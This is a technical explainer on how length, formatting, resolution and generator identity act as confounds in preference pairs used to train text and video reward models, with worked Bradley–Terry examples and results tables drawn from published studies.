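# Length, Resolution and Generator Identity as Confounds in Preference Data for Reward Models

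## What is a confound in preference data?

A reward model scores the output of another AI system, such as an answer, an image or a video clip, and the score should predict how much people will like that output. Developers need reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good-looking clip, but most people can compare two and pick the one they prefer. The reward model learns from a large collection of these choices. The two outputs in a comparison rarely differ only in quality. One is often longer or sharper, is full of headings and bullet points, or comes from a different system with its own style. If the better output also tends to be longer, a reward model can predict people's choices quite well by measuring length, and testing it on more pairs from the same collection will not reveal the problem.

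### Preference pairs and their labels

The unit of data is the preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with a label marking one as preferred. The label may come from a hired annotator following written instructions, a chat user who clicks on one of two answers, or another language model acting as judge. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many new projects skip human data altogether and rely on AI feedback. Some labels need no judge. In mathematics, for example, the label can go to a correct solution over an incorrect one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) pairs answers from two models and always labels the larger model's answer as preferred, which agreed with GPT-4o's preferences in 80.5% of cases.

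Annotators often answer on a scale, for instance five steps from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Developers usually reduce this to a winner and a loser before training, so the label doesn't record how strong the preference was or the reason for it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Video preference data can include more than one verdict per pair. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built the video reward model VideoReward from pairs judged separately on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. Three annotators judged each pair, and an extra reviewer settled disagreements.

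### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function, σ, of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

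loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer is 0.82. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.20, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator preferred the other one, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores much harder in the opposite direction.

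The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and a score of 3 on one prompt does not mean a better answer than a score of 1 on another. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A logistic regression puts weight on anything that helps predict the label, and the loss has no term for why the annotator chose as they did.

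Developers use the finished scores in several ways. In best-of-N, they sample N outputs and keep the one with the highest score. In filtering, they keep only high-scoring outputs and train a model on those. In reinforcement learning, they train a model, the policy, to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model (usually the policy's own starting point). The policy then maximises

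average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the price of drifting. The size of the scores matters here as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies. All these uses search for outputs with high scores, which means that they also search for whatever the scores reward by mistake.

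### Accuracy, chance and ties

The standard test of a reward model measures how often it gives the preferred output the higher score on pairs it has not seen. If every pair has a winner, random scores get 50% right, so 73% is a decent result and 51% is barely better than chance.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent ties, because its two win probabilities add up to one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that assign some probability to a tie. Liu and colleagues trained VideoReward with such an extension, set so that two clips with equal scores have a two-in-three chance of a tie. Their plain Bradley–Terry version had often given tied pairs sizeable score gaps.

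For testing, a researcher can drop the tied pairs or count them. Counting them turns the test into a choice among three answers (A wins, B wins, tie), and the researcher must decide how small a score gap counts as a tie. Liu and colleagues used a method that tries every threshold and keeps the most flattering one. They also ran random scores through it, and the results show how far the chance level can move:

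| Scores | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Random, GenAI-Bench (older, short clips) | 33.67% | 49.84% |
| Random, motion quality on VideoGen-RewardBench | 59.07% | 49.64% |
| VideoScore, same motion test | 59.05% | 51.09% |
| VisionReward, same motion test | 59.03% | 60.98% |
| VideoReward, same motion test | 66.03% | 74.70% |

An accuracy figure means little without knowing how ties were handled. Random scores are most accurate under this method when either every pair or no pair is labeled a tie. If 59% of pairs are ties, labeling every pair a tie gives 59% accuracy. VideoScore and VisionReward, two earlier video reward models, look equally useless when ties are counted, but VisionReward clearly beats chance on the pairs that have a winner.

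### One pair, several explanations

Suppose two generators (systems that produce outputs) receive a prompt that asks for a dog catching a ball. Generator A returns a 2-second clip at low resolution, and generator B returns a 6-second clip at high resolution. The annotator prefers B's clip, but the label doesn't show why. The dog may move more naturally in it, or the annotator may have liked the sharper picture, the extra four seconds, or a warm colour palette that B gives to everything.

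A confound in preference data is a feature that varies with quality across the dataset, so you can't tell from the labels whether people were judging the feature or the quality. A single ambiguous pair does no harm, but if the better clip is also longer, sharper and from generator B across thousands of pairs, then duration, resolution and generator identity are all confounds. Whether a feature is a confound depends on the dataset. Duration, for example, is not a confound if every clip lasts five seconds.

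Statisticians use "confound" more strictly, to mean a hidden common cause of what people receive and how they respond. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of medical experts who ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. Their expertise affects both the outputs and the labels. Length, by contrast, is a property of the output that is correlated with other properties. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar discuss that case as limited overlap, meaning that some combinations of features rarely occur. The looser sense of "confound" covers both cases.

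### Where the trouble gets in

A reward model can favour the 6-second clip because of which outputs were paired, how they were judged, or how the model learned from those judgments. It helps to distinguish these causes, because fixing one may not fix the others.

**Pairing.** Nobody needs to make a mistake for a confound to arise here. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a dataset gives away when the winners all come from one generator and the losers all from another. Let the winning generator use bullet points in a share p of its answers and the losing one in a share q. Someone who sees only whether each answer has bullet points, and tosses a coin when both or neither do, will guess the label correctly with probability

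1/2 + |p − q| / 2

With shares of 80% and 30%, the formula gives an accuracy of 75%. A reward model that reaches 75% on such data may have learned only to prefer bullet points. The result doesn't depend on quality or the number of pairs, so collecting more of the same data does not help. Averages can also hide the problem. If the winning generator uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the two gaps may cancel out over the whole dataset, but a model that can distinguish mathematics from conversation still exploits both.

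Drawing both winners and losers from a larger pool of generators makes generator identity less predictive of the label, because the same generator then wins some pairs and loses others. But a larger pool cannot remove a correlation that holds across models in general. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

How much this matters in practice is less settled. Geng and colleagues reported that labels based on model size alone worked about as well as GPT-4o's labels on most of their benchmarks. Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model and found an average change of −0.14 points on four benchmarks with data from a single pair of generators, against +4.80 points with the original data from many generators. The original data also used a language model as judge, but adding generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for most models.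 Both groups trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) gives one reason to distrust labels based on model size by distinguishing the gap in ability between two generators from the gap in quality within a particular pair. The stronger generator sometimes writes the worse answer, and labeling by generator still marks that answer as preferred.

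Judging can bias the labels even when the set of pairs is perfectly balanced. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that people make preference judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Length bias, a preference for longer outputs at equal quality, would enter in the same way, and AI judges have such biases too. But an apparent bias may also come from following the instructions. The guidelines that Liu and colleagues gave their annotators list clarity and richness of detail under visual quality, so an annotator who rates the high-resolution clip higher is following those guidelines.

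**Learning.** A reward model may learn the wrong rule even when the pairs are reasonable and the labels are correct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed the labels from a formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, which rules out human bias. They varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data, then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with the correlation reversed.

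| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The values in the middle column barely change, so an ordinary test would not have detected the damage. The reversed pairs were harder even for the model trained at zero correlation, so the training correlation does not explain the whole gap between the columns. But the fall from 64.5% to 57.8% does track that correlation. A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme, since the two ratings correlate at 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

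### Why more comparisons do not settle it

For many prompts, length is relevant to quality. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that a thorough explanation with evidence is longer than a vague one and usually deserves its better rating, and that users sometimes ask for length outright. A two-second video may be too short to show a dog catching a ball, running back and dropping it. The right length also depends on the task, so a summary should be more concise than a story. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as partly a real cause of quality, through comprehensiveness, and partly a stand-in for other things such as hedging and flattery. Correcting for all influence of length would therefore remove a real part of quality along with the bias.

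If quality and length always increase together in the same proportion, comparisons cannot show how much of the preference is due to length itself. Suppose a clip's score is a × quality + b × seconds, and in every pair the better clip is one unit better and four seconds longer. The score difference is then a + 4b. A model that scores only quality (a = 2, b = 0) predicts the label with probability 0.88. So does a model that scores only duration (a = 0, b = 0.5), and so does any other model with a + 4b = 2. These models have the same loss on every pair, so collecting more pairs of this kind would not distinguish them.

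A conflict pair, in which the superficial cue points to the worse output, distinguishes the two models. If the better clip is the 2-second one, the quality model still gives it a probability of 0.88, while the duration model gives it 0.12 and has a loss of 2.13. Real datasets usually contain some conflict pairs, so the two influences can be separated in principle, but doing so depends on a small and possibly unusual minority of the data. This is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for interventions, in which researchers deliberately vary one feature, over passive data collection. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) likewise adds approximate counterfactual answers to the training data to separate the causes of quality from features that merely accompany it.

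Interventions also have limits. The text outputs in *JudgmentBench* (2026) have quality levels fixed in advance, and in 99.3% of the original human comparisons the longer output was also the one designed to be better. The human judges picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so choosing the longer output every time would have matched the intended order far more often than they did. To examine the role of length, the researchers regenerated outputs to reverse the length order and collected 300 new judgments from 12 returning annotators. They acknowledge that this still does not isolate length bias, because longer texts may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a text to hit a word count can also change its quality.

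## Do people prefer longer answers and longer clips?

People tend to choose the longer of two texts, usually by a modest margin and only up to a point. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary preference pairs, in which the longer output also differs in other ways, so it rarely isolates length bias. In a small 2026 test on video, one annotator showed no clear preference for longer or shorter clips.

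### Short summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers had annotators compare AI summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 70% of the time, but those summaries were also longer. In *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the project, the researchers write that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Controlling for length reduced the 70% to 65%, so length accounted for about a quarter of the model's 20-point lead over an even split.

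To control for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. It had two inputs: which systems wrote the two summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In effect, this adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + b × log(length_A / length_B))

s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two generators, and b is how much length helps. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves a comparison of the generators. Some leaderboards now use this idea to adjust for style. But b includes the effect of everything that comes with length, including any useful content in the extra words, so the 5-point drop does not measure length bias alone.

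Length only weakly predicted which summary people preferred when both came from the same generator. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, on pairs from a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, always picking the longer summary would have matched the annotators' choices 54.4% of the time and the researchers' own choices 55.5% of the time (±4.3 points). The researchers had written the instructions, so the slight preference for length does not look like carelessness by hired staff. Annotators agreed with each other on 68.6% of these pairs, so length explains little of their agreement.

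### Chat answers

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic with about 160,800 training pairs of conversations with an AI assistant. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that the preferred responses average 956 characters (median 739) and the rejected ones 940 (median 716). The average difference is 16 characters, or about three words. The paper's sample rows contain whole conversations, so the averages may include earlier turns that both sides share. If so, the difference would still be 16 characters, but it would be a larger share of the final reply.

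An average difference of 16 characters doesn't show how often the longer answer wins. The average would be 16 if the two answers always differed by 80 characters and the longer one won 60% of the time, but also if they always differed by 320 characters and the longer one won 52.5% of the time. Oprea and Bâra report that most differences are close to zero and a few are very large, so a small number of long answers could move the average a lot. Length carries some information about the labels. When they added length as an input to a reward model, accuracy rose from 72% to 75%, compared with 78% for a toxicity score.

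*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that people and AI judges both slightly preferred longer answers, people a little more than the AI judges. This preference grew with the difference in length, and the AI judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. Beyond 100 words the preference weakened, and the researchers suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish because the models wrote poorly in some languages. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) similarly found that annotators gave longer answers higher quality scores until repetition became a problem.

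### Headings, lists and other style

Longer answers often have more formatting too, so a preference for lists can look like a preference for length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separated the two statistically, without deciding in advance which features to look for. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks its input into a few recognisable parts, then expressed each difference through 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described that feature in words. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

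They analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. These are some of the estimates:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 points | 16% |
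| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 points | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Verbose and detailed | +2 points | 25% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 points | 19% |
| Reddit | Long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 points | 20% |

LMArena is a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In Community Alignment, annotators choose among four answers that one model wrote to reflect different values. The Reddit data consists of comments written by people, and upvotes measure preference.

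Formatting has large effects in the first two datasets, even between answers of equal length. In Community Alignment, writing prose instead of a list hurts an answer more than including practical suggestions helps it. On Reddit, both concise advice and long explanations do well, perhaps because different questions need different kinds of answers. The regression holds word count constant, so these figures don't measure the effect of length itself.

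Movva and colleagues point out that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Some annotators in Community Alignment did explain their choices, though, and one chose an answer because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". For that reader, the list was part of the answer's quality. But preferences for prose or lists varied more between annotators than preferences about any other feature, and an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that scores an answer the same way for every user would learn the majority's taste and apply it to that 18% as well.

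### When the longer answer deserves to win

Annotators are doing their job if they choose a longer answer because it contains something the shorter one lacks. The instructions in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with capturing the essence of the post first and concision fifth. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so even the longest were short, and an extra phrase could easily add a point that the shorter summary had missed.

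In the same project, annotators edited summaries to improve them, and other annotators compared each edit with the original without knowing which was which. The researchers also scored both versions with their reward model.

| Edited version is | People preferred the edit | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |

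People preferred the edit in 85.6% of all comparisons, which implies that about three edits in four made the summary longer. People improving a short summary usually added to it, and most readers preferred the result. Readers also preferred the shorter version about three times out of four when the edit cut text. The 12-point gap between the two rows may mean that readers undervalue concision, or only that the cuts improved the summaries less. The reward model scored the longer edits above the originals about as often as people preferred them, but it scored the shorter edits higher 10 points less often than people preferred them, so it favoured length more than people did.

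A second case from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows how easily a regression can attribute the effect of substance to length. Annotators rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Crude summaries consisting of an article's first three sentences averaged 6.23, while the highlights written for the news site averaged 5.54. The three-sentence summaries were also about 50% longer, at 475 characters against 314. A linear regression predicted that they would score 5.68 at the highlights' length, which removes about 80% of their advantage. These numbers alone would make length bias look like a good explanation.

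The researchers then looked at the individual judgments and found that in 20 of 143 comparisons, annotators had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points above the highlights. Excluding those 20 would have narrowed the gap by about half a point, nearly as much as the regression estimate for the effect of length. Thirteen of the 20 highlights left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that was not in it. Shorter summaries do tend to omit more, but unsupported claims are faults regardless of length. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgments were reasonable.

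Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a general account of why length and preference go together. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the answer is to predict from the question. Quality then increases with the sum of the two:

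quality ∝ desirability + information mass

If this is right, people prefer longer answers only because those answers usually contain more information. A longer answer loses the comparison if the extra text makes it less correct or less consistent.

To test this, Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it gave under different prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. Answers pasted three times, which are longer but contain no more information, won less than half of their comparisons, as did verbose answers full of unrelated details. But repetition also makes an answer tiresome to read, which Hu and colleagues count as a loss of desirability, and that loss could be large enough to hide a real preference for length. Their measure of information also increases with unpredictability, so a useless string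 of random words would score highly.

The larger limitation is that this evidence comes mainly from GPT-4's judgments, so the account mostly explains how GPT-4 judges. In a case study that includes a human vote, GPT-4 chose the more verbose answer to a prompt asking whether a tweet was offensive, while the human chose the concise one. The account does fit some of the human results, because repetition adds words without adding information, and the annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* stopped rewarding length when it came from repetition.

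There are still reasons to suspect some bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that factual errors are more common in long answers (and in short ones), so someone who rewards length may be rewarding errors along with content. The same study found that when annotators had to check for specific errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than other annotators' scores did. An annotator with no reason to check facts may therefore be too easily impressed by a long answer.

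A very strong bias toward length is less plausible. The judges in *JudgmentBench* chose the longer output only about two-thirds of the time, even though it was nearly always the better one by design. A very strong bias should have produced a higher figure. The human evidence on text fits a modest preference for length, and a good part of that preference seems to reflect quality. Because these comparisons did not hold quality fixed, it is still unclear how strongly people would prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

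### Video clips

*ManimCode* (Liang and Liao, 2026) tested for a preference for longer videos while evaluating a model that writes programs for educational animations. An annotator watched 98 pairs of silent videos, each pairing one by this model with one by a general-purpose model, either GPT-4o or Qwen3.8-27B. Without knowing which model had made which video, the annotator chose the one that would be better to show to students, or called a tie. The annotator could answer only after each video had played for at least 90% of its length. The instructions were to consider correctness, coverage and readability, and they stated that length alone does not make a video better.

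Liang and Liao scored each verdict as 1 if their model's video won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. They regressed these scores on the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, so the slope is the effect of doubling one video's length relative to the other's. They fitted a separate baseline for each combination of opponent and test set so that differences in the systems' overall strength would not be mistaken for an effect of length. The slope was 0.03 per doubling, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. For an AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was 0.05, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.16.

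A slope of 0.03 means that doubling the relative length adds about 3 points to the expected win rate, counting ties as half a win. The interval runs from −9 to +13 points, so the test could easily have missed a preference of 5 or even 10 points. The test also relied on a single annotator, a member of the research team who was explicitly told not to favour length. Annotators without that instruction might behave differently.

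Even a precise slope would not isolate length bias, because the regression did not control for video quality. If the longer animations explained more, a positive slope could reflect good judgment. If they also had more overlapping labels or other defects, those could offset a real preference for length and leave the slope near zero. Showing annotators the same content at two durations would better isolate the effect of length.

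The test concerned the duration of animated diagrams and formulas, so it says little about realistic clips and nothing about resolution.

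## How do clip length, resolution and generator identity enter video preference data?

Clip length, resolution and generator identity mostly enter preference data together, through the choice of generators. A text-to-video system usually has a standard clip length, resolution and frame rate, and researchers who collect preference pairs often use its clips without standardising them. A pair from two systems can then differ in all three. On three public benchmarks, someone who knows only which two generators made the clips can guess the preferred one 74% to 78% of the time, which is more accurate than most reward models. It is much less certain how far reward models rely on recognising the generator.

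### Twelve generators and their defaults

The settings vary within the training data for VideoReward. Liu and colleagues collected 16,000 prompts, made about 108,000 clips with 12 generators, and had annotators compare 182,000 pairs.

| Generator | Date | Resolution | Duration | Pairs it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen2 | June 2023 | 768 × 1408 | 4 s | 13,000 |
| SVD | Nov 2023 | 576 × 1024 | 4 s | 13,000 |
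| Pika 1.0 | Dec 2023 | 720 × 1280 | 3 s | 13,000 |
| Vega | Dec 2023 | 576 × 1024 | 4 s | 13,000 |
| PixVerse v1 | Jan 2024 | 768 × 1408 | 4 s | 13,000 |
| HiDream | Jan 2024 | 768 × 1344 | 5 s | 300 |
| Dreamina | Mar 2024 | 720 × 1280 | 6 s | 68,000 |
| Luma | June 2024 | 752 × 1360 | 5 s | 57,000 |
| Gen3 | June 2024 | 768 × 1280 | 5 s | 55,000 |
| Kling 1.0 | June 2024 | 384 × 672 | 5 s | 33,000 |
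| PixVerse v2 | July 2024 | 576 × 1024 | 5 s | 58,000 |
| Kling 1.5 | Sept 2024 | 704 × 1280 | 5 s | 28,000 |

Newer generators make longer clips. Apart from HiDream, which hardly appears in the data, generators from before March 2024 make clips of 3 or 4 seconds, and later ones make clips of 5 or 6. Liu and colleagues also describe the later systems as smoother and more faithful. If annotators agree, longer clips will win more often even if no annotator cares about length.

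Length is less of a problem among the later systems, because five of the six make 5-second clips. The sixth, Dreamina, makes 6-second clips and appears in 68,000 pairs, so its clip is the longer one in at least 37% of the dataset. Those pairs alone cannot show whether annotators prefer longer clips or prefer Dreamina.

Resolution doesn't follow age as closely. Gen2 is the oldest system but is tied for the largest frame size, while Kling 1.0 has about a quarter as many pixels. Comparing an old system with large frames to a newer one with small frames may well produce a conflict pair, in which the higher-resolution clip is the worse one. Comparing Kling 1.0 with Kling 1.5 is less likely to produce one, because the newer version also has 3.5 times as many pixels. The published list gives no frame rates, so frame rate can't be checked in the same way.

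Every pair in this dataset contains clips from two different generators, so there are no preference labels for two clips made by the same generator with the same settings.

### What a reward model can see of these settings

A reward model usually receives a sample of a clip's frames, and the sampling method determines which of the clip's settings remain detectable. VideoReward samples two frames per second, so a 3-second clip becomes 6 frames and a 6-second clip becomes 12, which makes the difference in length easy to detect.

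Taking a fixed number of frames from each clip would hide its length but distort the motion. With 8 frames per clip, neighbouring frames are about 0.4 seconds apart in a 3-second clip and 0.75 seconds apart in a 6-second one, so the same walk would look twice as fast in the longer clip. Liu and colleagues found that sampling frames at a constant interval made judgments of motion significantly better, especially when clips varied in length. However, a constant interval also reveals length, because longer clips yield more frames.

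They also shrink each frame to roughly the area of a 448 × 448 picture. All 12 generators make larger frames than that, so frame size is no longer a cue, but the largest frames also lose much of their extra detail. If annotators watched the clips at full size and preferred one for its fine detail, the reward model has to predict that choice without the detail. It may then learn to use something else that goes with high resolution, such as the recognisable look of a particular generator.

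### From short clips to longer ones

Liu and colleagues compared their data with three earlier datasets. Two of them, VideoFeedback and LiFT-HRA, are the training data for the reward models VideoScore and LiFT. The third comes from VideoDPO, which trains a generator directly on preference pairs.

| Dataset | Resolution | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| VideoFeedback | 256 × 256 to 576 × 1024 | 1–3 s |
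| VideoDPO | 320 × 512 | 2 s |
| LiFT-HRA | 480 × 720 | 6 s |
| VideoReward's training data | 384 × 672 to 768 × 1408 | 3–6 s |

They argue that a reward model trained on short, low-resolution clips may miss fine detail and developments that take several seconds. For instance, a model trained only on 2-second clips can't learn from them that a character's face should still look the same after five seconds. The reward model may also give too much weight to glitches that newer generators rarely produce.

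VideoScore's results fit this argument. On GenAI-Bench, where clips last 2 to 2.5 seconds and most are about 320 × 512, it agreed with people on 71.7% of the pairs that had a winner. On VideoGen-RewardBench, where clips last 4 to 6 seconds and have higher resolution, agreement fell to 50.2%, about chance. Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of VideoScore on the same benchmarks in *IsoVRBench*, a newer benchmark for video reward models, and found smaller drops, from 70.4% to 61.1% and from 71.5% to 57.4%. The drop looks real, but its size depends on the version and the test procedure.

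Training on clips of matching length is not always enough. LiFT trained on 6-second clips but reached only 57.3% on the longer clips, about the same as its 58.4% on the short ones. It scores clips from 1 to 3, which often leaves two clips tied, so coarse scoring may be a bigger problem for it than length.

The opposite mismatch is also a concern. When Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on the short GenAI-Bench clips, they used its score for matching the prompt but not its scores for visual quality and motion. They explained that the older clips looked and moved too differently from the model's training data.

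Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, report the most striking difference between short and long clips. Their reward model answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a clip, such as whether the movement is smooth, and adds up the answers with weights fitted to people's choices. They compared it with other models on GenAI-Bench and on their own test set, MonetBench, where clips reach 6 seconds. These are the accuracies without ties:

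| Reward model | GenAI-Bench (about 2 s) | MonetBench (up to 6 s) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore (made for images) | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 (made for images) | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| VideoScore | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| VisionReward | 74.4% | 72.1% |

A model that scores still frames does slightly better than VisionReward on the short clips, but VisionReward is almost 10 points ahead of every other model on the longer ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer videos contain more information about movement, which the other models cannot judge.

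That may be true, but the two test sets also differ in their generators. GenAI-Bench uses ten, most of them early ones. MonetBench uses CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora, which also made the generated clips in VisionReward's training data. VisionReward may do well on MonetBench partly because of this overlap.

Li and colleagues' results on VideoGen-RewardBench help separate the effect of clip length from that of generator familiarity, because at least nine of the benchmark's twelve generators are closed systems that VisionReward was not trained on. VisionReward scored 73.8% on GenAI-Bench and 69.0% on VideoGen-RewardBench, a loss of 4.8 points instead of 2.3. PickScore fell further, from 74.1% to 62.6%. VisionReward therefore handles longer clips better than PickScore, but its lead is 6 points on these mostly unfamiliar generators, compared with 10 on MonetBench. A cleaner test would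 cut the 6-second clips to 2 seconds, collect new human labels, and compare the results with those for the full clips.

Six-second clips are now short. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VideoReward on clips of about 12 seconds, twice the length of the longest clips in VideoReward's training data. With ties counted, VideoReward matched people's verdicts on 61.3% of pairs for appearance and 40.1% for motion. HPSv3, which scores single frames, reached 73.7% for appearance. The test clips came from world models, which generate a scene that the user can move a camera through, so they differed from the training clips in type as well as length.

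### Guessing the winner without watching

To find out how much generator identity reveals about the labels, Li and colleagues built a content-blind probe, a predictor that never sees the clips. It works like this:

1. Take the pairs that have a winner and split them into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. In the other four, count which generator won more often each time the same two generators met.
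3. For each pair in the part set aside, guess that the clip from the more successful generator won.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, and count the correct guesses.

The predictor learns only which generator is favoured in each pair. That is at most 66 facts for 12 generators, and six for the four generators in VBench-2.0.

| Benchmark | Generators | Generator identity alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
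|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The predictor does well because the generators have very different win rates. On VideoGen-RewardBench, EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8% of its comparisons and Kling 1.5 wins 80.9%. If one generator beats another in 80% of their comparisons, always choosing the first generator's video gives 80% accuracy. If the generators were evenly matched, the predictor would be right about half the time.

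The predictor is wrong on 22.6% of the pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench, or roughly 4,700. These are the conflict pairs for generator identity, in which people preferred the clip from the generator that usually loses.

Li and colleagues report that VideoReward's accuracy on VBench-2.0 was 56.3% on a set of 11,029 pairs and 50.6% on the 2,494 pairs with a winner across four of the benchmark's dimensions. The predictor's 78.2% was measured on the smaller set, so 50.6% is the figure to compare it with.

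These results show that generator identity is very informative about which clip is preferred in these benchmarks. They don't show that reward models use it, because a model that judged every clip purely on its merits would also prefer most of Kling 1.5's clips to EasyAnimate's. The comparison between the predictor and VideoReward is also uneven, since the predictor learns from four-fifths of each benchmark's own labels, while VideoReward learned from other pairs.

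UnifiedReward-2.0 scored 77.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, about the same as the predictor, and 80.5% on GenAI-Bench. The related UnifiedReward-Flex scored 74.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, 3 points below the predictor, and 80.8% on GenAI-Bench. Both models beat the predictor by more than 6 points on GenAI-Bench, which suggests that their scores reflect something about individual clips. However, the predictor may be a little weak on that benchmark, because the 1,270 pairs are spread over 45 match-ups. With only about 28 pairs for each, it will sometimes choose the wrong favourite.

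Another result suggests that GenAI-Bench mainly tests whether a reward model can distinguish strong generators from weak ones. Li and colleagues paired clips that a large and a smaller version of the generator Wan made from the same prompt, and counted the large version's clip as better. The nine reward models ranked in the same order on these pairs as on GenAI-Bench.

### Does VideoReward favour generators it knows?

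Li and colleagues looked for signs that VideoReward has learned a ranking of generators. For each generator in VBench-2.0, they calculated how often people preferred its clips and how often VideoReward gave them the higher score.

| Generator | Wins, people | Wins, VideoReward | Difference | In VideoReward's training list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 64.6% | 70.9% | +6.3 | Yes, in other versions |
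| Sora | 61.9% | 47.9% | −14.0 | No |
| HunyuanVideo | 47.6% | 41.1% | −6.5 | No |
| CogVideo | 28.1% | 40.9% | +12.8 | No |

They count Kling and CogVideo as generators in VideoReward's training data, and Sora and HunyuanVideo as absent from it. On that reading, VideoReward overrates the two generators it was trained on and underrates the others. CogVideo seems to be an especially informative case, because VideoReward gives it a win rate of 40.9%, close to its 44.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench and far above the 28.1% that people gave it here.

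But this reading assumes that VideoGen-RewardBench is training data. The benchmark's own page, KwaiVGI's *VideoGen-RewardBench*, describes it as a test set with clips from a separate collection called VideoGen-Eval. Liu and colleagues' list of 12 training generators includes Kling 1.0 and 1.5 but no CogVideo model, and VBench-2.0 uses a different version of Kling. If that list is complete, the pattern does not hold, because the largest overestimate is for a generator that VideoReward never trained on.

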